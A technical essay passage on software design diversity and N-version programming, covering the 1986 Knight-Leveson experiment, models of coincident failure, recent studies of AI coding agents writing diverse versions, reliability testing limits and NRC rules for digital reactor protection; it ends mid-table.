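Knight taught at the University of Virginia and Leveson at the University of California, Irvine. Nine students at Virginia and 18 at Irvine each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified missile-defence system. Each program received up to 100 radar points and checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combined the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no values, and the researchers counted a run as a failure if any value was wrong or the program crashed.

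To keep the programs separate, the researchers did not let the students discuss the work with each other, and they handled questions about the specification by email so that nobody picked up a hint in conversation. They corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had exposed. They also gave all the students the same function for comparing decimal numbers, so that harmless differences in rounding would not look like failures.

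Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of every version. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their results with those of a "gold" program that had already been tested several million times. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If such events occurred every ten minutes, a million would take about 20 years.

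Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 per cent. But they often failed together:

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

In total, at least two versions failed on 1,255 inputs. To compare this with chance, let *p*₁ be the failure rate of version 1, *p*₂ that of version 2, and so on. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

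*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

*P*₁ = *P*₀ × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂/(1 − *p*₂) + … + *p*₂₇/(1 − *p*₂₇)].

The remainder, 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, is the probability that two or more fail. With the measured failure rates, this gives about 127 inputs in a million, as calculated in *Reliability via N-version programming?* on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code. Chance would typically move the count up or down by about the square root of 127, or 11. The observed count exceeded the expected one by about 100 times that amount. Knight and Leveson give the exact statistic as 100.51, and anything above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

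Programs written by students at different universities also failed on the same inputs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 of the million inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 of those. Version 20 failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, they would most likely have had no failures in common.

Voting still reduced the failure rate. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, averaged the results over every possible trio of the 27 versions. A single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million and a voted trio on about 37, a 19-fold reduction. If versions with the same failure rates had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on about one input in a million, a reduction of more than 600-fold. The beta-factor model gives the same 19-fold reduction when β is 5 per cent.

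### Which faults coincided

The 27 programs contained 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Many of the faults confined to one program were slips. In one program, a function call used the *y*-coordinate of the wrong point, which caused 1,297 failures. Another programmer forgot to set a function's result on one path, so the function returned whatever was in memory.

The shared faults were more often mistakes of understanding. One condition depended on whether three radar points lay on a straight line, and some programmers tested this by calculating the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if that angle is either 180 degrees or zero, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these values. The resulting fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed in all 37 of those cases.

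Programs with the same fault do not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ in borderline cases. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times.

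Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) also found the reverse in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, where apparently different mistakes caused failures on the same inputs. They explain that some inputs are special cases that cause difficulty in several parts of a solution. Three points almost in line, for example, might cause errors in the angle calculation in one version and the circle calculation in another. Finding and removing identical mistakes would therefore not eliminate all coincident failures. The researchers also concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent such faults.

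The missile problem may also have been unusually unfavourable to voting because of what Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calls error masking. Many of the launch conditions are true if any suitable group of radar points satisfies them. A program that wrongly rejects one group still gives the right answer if another group satisfies the condition. The programs' mistakes therefore stay hidden on inputs with many such groups and become visible together on inputs with only one, even if the programs make their internal errors independently. Bishop estimates that masking can make coincident failures ten or a hundred times more common than they would be if the programs failed independently. Masking alone could account for the tenfold excess, but the programs also shared faults, so it was not the only cause.

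### The dispute over method

Avižienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, objected mainly that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise and not N-version programming. Its programmers were students who had worked alone on a course assignment, from a six-page specification and with no prescribed development method. In a later flight-control experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), paid teams of two worked full time for 12 weeks from a 64-page specification, each team in a different programming language. The critics argued that a process like UCLA's would have removed most of the faults before the main tests began.

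Joseph also disputed the definition of failure, arguing that a voted system gives a wrong result only if a majority of versions make similar errors. If the versions are wrong in different ways, the voter finds no majority and outputs nothing.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were better than their critics'. Their programs failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, while the versions in an earlier UCLA experiment had failed on 27 per cent. They conceded that the UCLA test cases might have been chosen to be difficult. The flight-control study had found few identical faults, but it had not measured how often versions failed together, even though a voter compares only their outputs.

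They also thought the long specification had reduced diversity. It prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the teams few decisions to make differently. In reply to Joseph, they said that a system has failed if it produces no output when it should. That is true of a fail-operational system, but a fail-passive one, such as the A310's flap control, benefits when its versions are wrong in different ways, because any large disagreement stops it safely.

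Some of the best evidence for the critics came from a later flight-control experiment by Lyu and He, which used a stricter process. Bishop reports that seven of its 12 versions contained no known faults after the first acceptance test, and 11 after the second. After the first test, the average trio of versions was about 13 times more reliable than a single version. No fault caused by the specification survived the acceptance tests. These results support the claim that careful development reduces shared faults, though they do not show that the remaining failures were independent.

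Meanwhile, a NASA-led experiment had repeated the test of independence with 20 versions from four universities. Kelly took part, and the development method was close to UCLA's, but the researchers again rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. Bishop puts the average trio's improvement in that experiment at only about fourfold.

The criticism that the programmers were students is harder to dismiss, since none of these university experiments used professional teams. But experience did not guarantee different mistakes. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience made faults that coincided with those of a Virginia student who had none.

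In a European project called PODS, teams of experienced programmers from England, Norway and Finland each wrote a version of a simple reactor protection program. When the researchers compared the finished versions, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the specification, not from the programmers' own mistakes. Two of these faults appeared in two versions each. With experienced programmers, the specification may therefore be the main source of coincident failures.

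Bishop concludes that the 1986 experiment "did a service to the computing community" by showing that nobody can assume independence. Knight and Leveson claimed less than some of their critics suggested. They rejected independence for one problem, said that the result might not extend to others, and did not say that N-version programming should never be used.

### One good program or three ordinary ones

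Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, accepted that versions fail together and asked whether a fixed budget is better spent on three ordinary programs and a voter or on one very good program. If the average trio is 19 times more reliable than one of its members, the single program would have to be more than 19 times more reliable than an ordinary one to do better. Hatton judged that even the best methods of the time did not achieve this. He concluded that separate versions were the better choice, especially where failures were expensive, and suggested that their advantage would probably grow as the versions improved.

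Littlewood and colleagues tested this last step. To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst of the 27 versions one at a time and recalculated the advantage of voting. The advantage fell from 19 times to 7 times after they removed the four worst versions. It then rose unevenly, reaching 92 times after 15 removals, and this rise broadly supports Hatton.

The NASA data showed the opposite pattern. Researchers ran those programs under six sets of conditions, with various simulated sensor failures. Under the easiest conditions, a single version failed on 38 inputs in a million, and voting made the average trio only twice as reliable. Under the conditions where voting helped most, a single version failed on about 6,400 inputs in a million, and the trio was 64 times more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question,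 but the comparison shows that a buyer cannot assume the factor of 19 will hold for a different set of programs.

A simpler calculation gives the probability that at least two of the three programs in a trio have no faults. If a fraction *q* of all versions is faultless, this probability is 3*q*² − 2*q*³, which is again the two-out-of-three formula. In the 1986 experiment *q* was 6 out of 27, so only about 13 per cent of trios would have a faultless majority. Most of the benefit therefore had to come from faulty versions failing on different inputs. If 90 per cent of versions are faultless, a trio has a 2.8 per cent chance of lacking a faultless majority, while a single version has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty. Bishop observes that software diversity is therefore most trustworthy when the programs are already likely to be correct.

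Before the system enters service, engineers can also run the extra versions on many test inputs and investigate every disagreement, without having to work out the right answers beforehand. In a repeat of the PODS tests, this method found 31 of 33 distinct faults. In a study of the launch programs, which counted a fault as detected only if a majority vote exposed it, the method found 18 of 27. Agreement between versions does not prove them correct, because versions that share a fault can give the same wrong answer.

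### AI coding agents repeat the experiment

Three programs cost roughly three times as much to write as one, which limited N-version programming mainly to safety-critical systems. Extra versions are now much cheaper because of AI coding agents, in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code with little human help.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave agents the 1986 specification word for word. They used five coding tools and 23 models, including several from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and asked each combination for a version in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case acceptance test. Twelve of the 21 rejected attempts did not produce the required program at all.

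Ron and colleagues ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs, and 27 of the programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. They too therefore rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The excess looks smaller than in 1986, at just under four times instead of ten, but one very poor program distorts the comparison. It failed on 10,469 inputs, and its chance overlaps with the others account for about 85 of the expected 115. Dividing the programs by language gives a clearer picture:

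| Language | Programs | Expected coincident failures | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 5 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 3 | 419 |

The observed number is the same in each row because the same family of mistakes appears in programs in all three languages. Two of the launch conditions require a program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The answer depends on the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many of the agents' programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points.

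The smallest circle that encloses three points is often their circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three, but not when the points form a long, flat triangle. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) encloses all three, while the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 8, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they do not.

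Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation fits two other conditions, where a rounding rule left it unclear how to compare angles. It is less convincing for the circle, because the requirement to fit three points inside it is clear enough. The mistake is in the geometry, much like the missing case in the students' straight-line test.

### What the vote removed

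Ron and colleagues then combined the 48 programs into all 17,296 possible trios. A single program failed 387 times on average, compared with 131 times for a voted trio. They call their results the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

| | Single programs | Voted trios |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures | 387 | 131 |
| Share that never failed | 56% | 68% |
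| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

The one poor program produced more than half of all the failures and greatly raised the single-program average, which would have been 173 without it. In a trio, the other two programs outvote it whenever it fails alone, so voting removes nearly all of its effect.

Voting protects much less against the circle mistake. The published totals fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and two others both fail on a separate ten. Any trio with at least two of the 18 would then fail on all 419, just as each of the 18 does alone. There are 5,406 such trios, so voting would reduce the chance of getting the circle mistake only from 37.5 per cent for a random program to 31 per cent for a random trio.

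About two-thirds of the trios never failed and nearly all the rest failed on 419 inputs, so hardly any trio had a failure count near the mean of 131. Voting masked the faults that only one program had, but not the one that many shared.

The agents' programs had, on average, a little over half as many failures as the programs students wrote in 1986. But voting reduced the average number of failures by a factor of only three, compared with 19 for the students' programs. In 1986, at most eight of the 27 versions failed on the same input, and that happened on only two inputs.

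The study used only one problem and one program from each combination of tool, model and language, so a second run could give different numbers. The specification had also been in print for 40 years, and some models' training data may have included it or solutions to it. All 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex tool ran without a failure, so voting would have had no measurable benefit for anyone who had known to choose Codex.

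### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a much wider range of problems. They took 224 tasks from programming contests and had 12 models solve each one in five languages. In their prompts, they either simply asked for a program, told the model to reason step by step, or asked for an unconventional solution. They generated five programs for each combination.

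The researchers discarded the approximately 41 per cent of programs that failed any of three basic tests. They had also excluded problems that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed, since these would show little about differences between programs.

Researchers measured the effectiveness of voting by dividing the actual gain by the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Suppose a single program has an 88 per cent chance of passing every test for its problem, and a trio with independent failures would have a 93 per cent chance. If the real trio reaches 90 per cent, it has gained two of the expected five percentage points, so its effectiveness is 0.4.

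The measured results were close to this example. Reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The effectiveness of voting was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five, and it fell when the programs had something in common:

| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt type | 0.41 | 0.42 |
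| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Mixing models thus helped most. Asking one model for an unconventional solution, or for the same solution in another language, was a poor substitute. For all 12 models, combining three programs helped more when the other two came from other models than when all three came from the same model.

Groups from a single model had raw reliability scores of 0.92 and 0.94, which seems to contradict this. Nogueira and colleagues explain that the strongest models passed the first three tests more often and therefore supplied more of these groups. The groups' scores reflect the quality of the individual programs more than the benefit of voting.

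Programs that failed in different ways sometimes did so for the same reason. The researchers examined about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems by hand. One problem was to decide which values on a grid were connected, and 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them made the same basic mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. In another problem, many programs used a slow method and ran out of time on the same large inputs.

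The independence baseline assumes that all the tests for a problem are equally difficult. If some are harder for every model, programs with nothing else in common will still tend to fail on them together. To reduce this effect, the researchers compared pairs of programs separately on ordinary inputs and on boundary inputs, such as the largest values that a problem allowed. Even on ordinary inputs, about two-thirds of pairs failed together significantly more often than the baseline predicted. On boundary inputs, 72 per cent did.

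The study left out the largest models, partly because of their cost. Contest problems are also much smaller than most real software. The inputs that caused failures overlapped less among the stronger models than among the weaker ones, so newer models could work better in combination. One pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved an effectiveness of 0.69 with five programs.

Even the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, did not beat the best single model. The pair reached 97 per cent, while GPT-OSS alone passed every test for a problem 98 per cent of the time. Contrary to Hatton's conclusion, one good version was better than several on these problems, provided that the user could identify the best model beforehand.

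## Why independent development does not give independent failure

A year before Knight and Leveson published their experiment, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that independently written programs should be expected to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. This holds even if the programmers never communicate or copy each other, as long as some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

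Their model starts from all the programs that teams might write from one specification. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the probability that a program chosen at random from this population fails on *x*. If one program in ten fails on an input with three points in a straight line, θ is 0.1 for such an input. Later authors call θ the difficulty function. An input can be difficult for any reason, including an ambiguous specification or the error masking that Bishop described.

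Independent development means choosing each program separately. On any given input, two such programs both fail with probability θ(*x*)², exactly as if they were two unrelated coins. But nobody knows which input will come next, so the probability that matters is the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E is the average, and the variance Var(θ) measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The first term on the right is the figure for independent failures. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

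### One hard input in a hundred

Suppose θ, the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input, is 0.1 on 1 per cent of inputs and zero on the rest. A single version then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 1,000. Two versions fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² of inputs, or one in 10,000. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on only one input in a million.

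If the first version fails, the input must be among the hard 1 per cent, so the chance that the second will also fail on it rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten.

Voting between three versions fails on 0.01 × (3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³) of inputs, or 280 in a million, which is about 3.6 times better than a single version. Independent failures would have made it 333 times better. In every row below, a single version fails on one input in 1,000, but the difficulty is concentrated in a different share of the inputs:

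| Share of inputs that are hard | θ on those inputs | Two versions both fail, per million inputs | Two-out-of-three vote fails, per million inputs | Improvement over one version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 1 | 3 | 333 times |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10 | 30 | 34 times |
| 1% | 0.1 | 100 | 280 | 3.6 times |
| 0.2% | 0.5 | 500 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.17% | 0.6 | 600 | 1,080 | worse than one version |
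| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |

Testing one version at a time would give the same result in all six cases. In the last row, every team makes the same mistake, so three separately written programs are no better than three copies of one.

Adding versions helps less than the independence formula predicts. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case in which nearly 99 per cent of inputs were easy for every program and no input caused more than a tenth of the programs to fail. A vote among five versions was about 90 times more reliable than a single version, but it would have been more than two million times more reliable if the versions had failed independently. Reducing failures below one in a billion inputs took 17 versions, whereas five would have been enough with independent failures.

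On inputs where θ exceeds 0.5, each extra version makes a wrong majority more likely. These inputs limit how far adding versions can reduce the overall probability of failure, and in another of Eckhardt and Lee's cases that probability was lowest with seven versions. The coding agents' circle mistake appeared in 18 of 48 programs, which is below the 0.5 threshold, so a vote of 21 programs would fail on the affected inputs only about 12 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for a vote of three. If 60 per cent of the programs had contained the mistake, the vote of 21 would have failed more often than the vote of three.

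All these results are averages over the programs that teams might have written. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, and in the 1986 experiment some single programs were more reliable than some trios. Engineers normally cannot measure θ, because that would require many programs written for the same job. The model therefore cannot predict the reliability of a particular system, but it does show that separate development alone does not justify multiplying two programs' failure probabilities.

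Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that the same mathematics applies to hardware under varying stress. For pitot probes, *x* would be the weather and θ(*x*) the probability that a probe ices up in that weather.

### Making different things difficult

Eckhardt and Lee's two versions come from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods, A and B, such as different languages, tools or testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function, and

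P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard under A also tend to be hard under B, and zero if the two difficulties are unrelated. It is negative if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, in which case the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

To see how different the methods would have to be, suppose that each has θ = 0.1 on 1 per cent of inputs and zero elsewhere, but that the two sets of hard inputs only partly overlap:

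| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard under B | Both fail, per million inputs | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | positive |
| 50% | 50 | positive |
| 10% | 10 | positive |
| 1% | 1 | zero |
| 0% | 0 | negative |

Even matching the independent rate would require 99 of every 100 inputs that are hard under A to be easy under B. Changing the programming language is unlikely to achieve this, particularly when the difficulty comes from the problem itself. The coding agents made the same geometrical mistake in Pascal, Python and Rust.

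Negative covariance does occur. Littlewood and Miller found it in data from an experiment with deliberately seeded errors, although the covariance in the 1986 data was positive. Bishop describes pairs of faults from early versions of the PODS reactor protection programs that could never cause failures together, because one could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0. Nobody had planned this, and it is hard to see how a project manager could plan for such pairs of faults.

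Requiring different methods (forced diversity) can also make failure more likely. If programs written with method A fail on 10 per cent of A's hard inputs, and programs written with method B fail on 20 per cent of those same inputs, an A–B pair fails together twice as often as two A programs, however much the methods differ on other inputs. With majority voting, three equally good methods can be worse than one. If the hard inputs fall into three equal groups and each method always fails on a different pair of groups, exactly two of the three versions fail on each hard input. The vote therefore fails on all the hard inputs, while a single version fails on only two-thirds of them.

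Littlewood and colleagues still recommend forced diversity where the methods are about equally good and either channel can make the system safe by itself, but they object to claiming a numerical value for its benefit. Engineers may know which mistakes a method tends to prevent, but they seldom know how often the remaining mistakes will cause failures in service. Littlewood and Miller needed 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other to calculate the covariance in the seeded-error data, while a real project has only one program from each method.

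Testing the two versions separately in each mode of operation gives a partial check. The tester multiplies their failure probabilities within each mode, then averages the results over the modes. A regulator can refuse any claim that the probability of both failing is lower than this average. In the first worked example, a tester who treated the hard 1 per cent as a separate mode would get the correct figure of one in 10,000. The true probability will usually be higher than the calculated average, because difficulty also varies within each mode.

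### Why testing cannot settle the question

An alternative is to run the complete system and count its failures. This works for modest reliability targets. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λ*t*). To be 99 per cent confident that the rate is no worse than λ, a tester needs a failure-free run of 4.6/λ hours, the point at which this probability falls to 1 per cent.

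| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free test for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| One in 10,000 hours | 46,000 hours, or about 5 years |
| One in a million hours | 4.6 million hours, or about 525 years |
| One in a billion hours | 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and a failure-free test of that length would give only 63 per cent confidence in the aviation target. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same figure for a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, ten copies running side by side would take 114,000 years, on average, to produce one failure. Even a large fleet does not fly enough hours. Rushby, in *Explaining Certification*, puts the whole Airbus A320 family's experience at about 100 million hours, and an aircraft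 must be certified before it can join a fleet.

Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as its developers remove bugs. They fitted such a trend to six programs and assumed that it would continue perfectly. Finding the last bug that had to be removed would still have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The other shortcut is to test faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can try ten inputs a second, the expected test time falls to about 16 months. But a flight control computer already handles ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so this shortcut would save little time.

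N-version programming lets testers measure the modest reliability of each version, but it avoids the problem only if they can also show that the versions fail independently. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. Independent failures would coincide about once in ten billion hours, but suppose the true figure is once in ten million. A 100-year test would have a 92 per cent chance of showing no coincident failure. The testers might reasonably conclude that the versions were independent, and overestimate the pair's reliability a thousandfold.

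A voted system fails at least as often as any two of its versions fail together, so for the system to fail less than once in a billion hours, every pair of versions must fail together less often than that. Measuring a pair's joint failure rate at that level takes as long as testing the whole system. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can show that programs do not fail independently, because the programs they tested failed often enough for the researchers to count coincident failures. Much more reliable programs fail too rarely for any feasible experiment to show that they fail independently.

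### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Butler and Finelli saw only two options, to relax the requirement or to give up measuring whether a system meets it. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) proposed a different kind of argument for a system with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is complex and presumably contains faults, so its makers claim only that it rarely fails. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may have no faults that could ever cause a failure in service. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect".

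Let *p*_A be the probability that A fails when the system needs it, and let *q*_B be the probability that B is not perfect. Then

P(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *q*_B.

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 per cent chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

This multiplication is valid, unlike the earlier one, because A's failure on a demand does not make B more likely to contain a fault. B was either perfect or imperfect before the demand arrived. A's failure does suggest that the demand was hard, which makes a faulty B more likely to fail too. But the formula already accounts for any similarity between their difficult inputs, because it makes the most pessimistic assumption about an imperfect B, that it fails every time A does.

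The figure of one in 100,000 is still an average over two possibilities. If B is perfect, the system never fails, and if B is imperfect, it may fail on one demand in 1,000. An average may not satisfy a regulator who needs assurance about one particular plant or aircraft.

Much also depends on how *q*_B is estimated. A perfect channel must never fail in service, so a program that exactly follows a mistaken requirement is imperfect. Mathematical proof can reduce the chance of a programming mistake, but it cannot by itself show that the requirement is right. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposed experiments to check whether following a software standard justifies confidence that a program has no faults. By the same arithmetic as before, supporting a 1 per cent figure with 99 per cent confidence would take about 460 comparable programs, all fault-free,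 which is feasible, unlike half a million years of testing. However, it is hard to establish that each program is fault-free, because it may have faults that nobody has found yet.

An assessor is also uncertain about both *p*_A and *q*_B, and the two uncertainties may be linked, because someone who has misunderstood the plant may be too optimistic about both channels. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues therefore look for cautious claims that do not assume the assessor's beliefs about the channels are independent. They also relax the requirement of perfection to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that it makes no practical difference.

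The argument suits a system that can safely stop, since a simple channel can be enough to order a shutdown. It is harder to apply to an aircraft in flight, where B would have to keep the aircraft under control or supervise a computer that does. A simple monitor could shut down a healthy computer, as the A330's monitors did at Taipei, so its makers would also have to show that it never acts when it should not.

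## Software common-cause failure in nuclear plant protection

A simple backup is more useful to a nuclear reactor than to an aircraft, because stopping the chain reaction is almost always safe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relied on this advantage in 1993, when it told companies seeking approval for a computerised protection system to assume that identical software would fail in every redundant channel at once, and to show that a different means could still protect the plant.

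### Four channels and two votes

A reactor protection system monitors temperature, pressure and other measurements. When one of them passes its limit, the system trips the reactor by driving control rods into the core, where they absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so the system may also have to start emergency cooling.

Because accidents are rare, the protection system seldom has to act. Engineers therefore express its reliability as the probability that it fails when needed (on demand), rather than as a failure rate per hour.

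A common arrangement has four channels and trips the reactor when at least two of them call for it. One false signal cannot shut down the plant, and two dead channels cannot prevent a trip. The system fails to trip only if at least three channels fail. If each fails independently with probability *p*, the probability of this is

4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ = 4*p*³ − 3*p*⁴,

or about 4 in a billion when *p* is 0.001.

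Three channels would also protect the plant well, but the fourth makes testing easier. A channel with a hidden fault may look healthy until an accident, so technicians have to test every channel regularly. With enough redundancy, they can test a complete channel, from sensor to actuator, while the plant is running, according to the National Academies' *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997). They can bypass the channel, which removes its vote, or hold it in the tripped state, which makes it vote permanently for a shutdown:

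| Channels | Votes needed from the other channels | Probability of failing to trip | False signals that would trip the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, all working normally | Not applicable | 4 in a billion | Two |
| Four, one bypassed | Two of three | 3 in a million | Two |
| Four, one held tripped | One of three | 1 in a billion | One |
| Three, one bypassed | Two of two | 2 in 1,000 | Two |
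| Three, one held tripped | One of two | 1 in a million | One |

When one channel of a three-channel system is being tested, bypassing it leaves the plant with less protection than a single channel would give, while holding it tripped allows one false signal to shut the plant down. A four-channel system avoids both problems because the other three channels can still take a two-out-of-three vote.

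The National Academies describe two other safeguards. Plants have a second way to stop the chain reaction, by injecting a liquid that absorbs neutrons, and each accident should produce at least two different warning signals. For example, if coolant stops flowing through the core, the pressure and the reactor outlet temperature both rise. The second signal helps only if it does not pass through the same faulty equipment as the first.

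### Why software raised a new question

Analogue channels could also fail from a shared cause, and by 1969 US regulators were asking manufacturers to look for such causes. But engineers could usually assume that shared failures would develop slowly, through corrosion or wear, as Preckshot explains in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*. Wyman and Johnson similarly note in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that common-mode hardware failures are often spread out in time. If four identical amplifiers drift out of calibration over a year, a technician who tests one channel each month will probably find the problem before three channels have failed.

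Software does not wear out, so regular tests may give no warning. Four copies of a program can pass every test for years and then all fail in the same accident. If the fault appears on one demand in 10,000, the system fails at least that often, which is 25,000 times as often as the formula for independent channels predicts.

Digital equipment also combines functions that older plants kept apart. One computer may check the temperature, check the pressure and start the emergency cooling, so a single programming error could disable all three. An NRC document summarising a 1991 staff paper warned that common-mode failures could defeat several layers of protection as well as the redundancy within each layer.

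### The Commission's four points

In April 1993 the NRC's staff proposed a policy in a paper called SECY-93-087. The commissioners approved a modified version that July, with four points:

1. The applicant must assess the plant's defences and show that it has dealt with vulnerabilities to common-mode failure.
2. It must analyse each assumed common-mode failure in combination with each event in the plant's accident analysis, and show that the design has enough diversity for every combination.
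3. If a common-mode failure could disable a safety function, the plant must have a different means of performing that function or another suitable one. The applicant must document why the same failure is unlikely to affect both.
4. The main control room must have displays and controls, independent of the safety computers and different from them, so that operators can start critical safety functions by hand.

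The commissioners made the staff's proposal less strict. According to the NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087*, they classed these failures as "beyond design-basis events", a category for events too unlikely to be fully covered in the plant's design. Applicants could therefore analyse them with realistic rather than deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The commissioners also dropped the requirement for the manual controls to be "safety grade", and turned detailed requirements, such as hard wiring, into guidance that the staff would apply case by case.

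Benner and Arndt, in *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure*, write that the staff originally considered software common-cause failure possible but unlikely, and required a means of coping with it. An applicant could therefore use ordinary plant equipment as the backup if it was good enough for the job, and nobody had to estimate how unlikely the failure was.

### Assuming the failure and running each accident

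Preckshot, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, set out a method for this assessment in 1994. The method developed from a 1979 study of a Westinghouse protection system and later studies of four other reactor designs.

The analyst first divides the system into blocks. A block is the smallest part whose internal failures will not spread to other equipment, such as one computer or one data network. Several processor cards that share a power supply and a data bus count as one block. Two programs on the same computer normally count as one block too, because the operating system that keeps them apart could fail.

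Next, the analyst decides which blocks are similar enough to fail together. Preckshot lists six kinds of diversity to compare: design, equipment, function, people, signals and software. Within each kind, some differences are stronger evidence of diversity than others. A change from digital to analogue technology counts for more than a new arrangement of the same components, and different algorithms count for more than different programming languages. The coding agents' shared mistake in Pascal, Python and Rust supports the ranking of algorithms above languages.

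Using different brands may add very little protection against common-cause failure, since two suppliers can put their own labels on the same manufacturer's circuit board. Hiring a separate company with little nuclear experience can also introduce basic errors that a more experienced company would avoid.

The analyst then assumes that one kind of block fails in all four divisions, the physically separate sets of protection equipment. The exact programming error does not matter. The analyst also assumes that each failed block produces the most harmful credible output and that any timer meant to detect a stopped computer misses the failure. All other equipment works normally but responds to the wrong signals it receives.

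The analyst still assumes that the block has failed and checks every event in the plant's accident analysis for another signal or system that would act in time. For events likely to occur during the plant's life, such as a loss of outside power, the radiation dose must stay below 10 per cent of the regulatory limit for accidents, and the reactor's cooling circuit must remain intact. For rarer accidents, the dose may reach the full limit, but the containment building must also remain intact.

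The analyst repeats the whole exercise for each kind of block. With ten kinds of block and 30 events, that makes 300 cases. The loss-of-flow accident shows what three of them might look like in a simple design:

| Block that fails in all four divisions | Temperature signal | Pressure signal | What trips the reactor |
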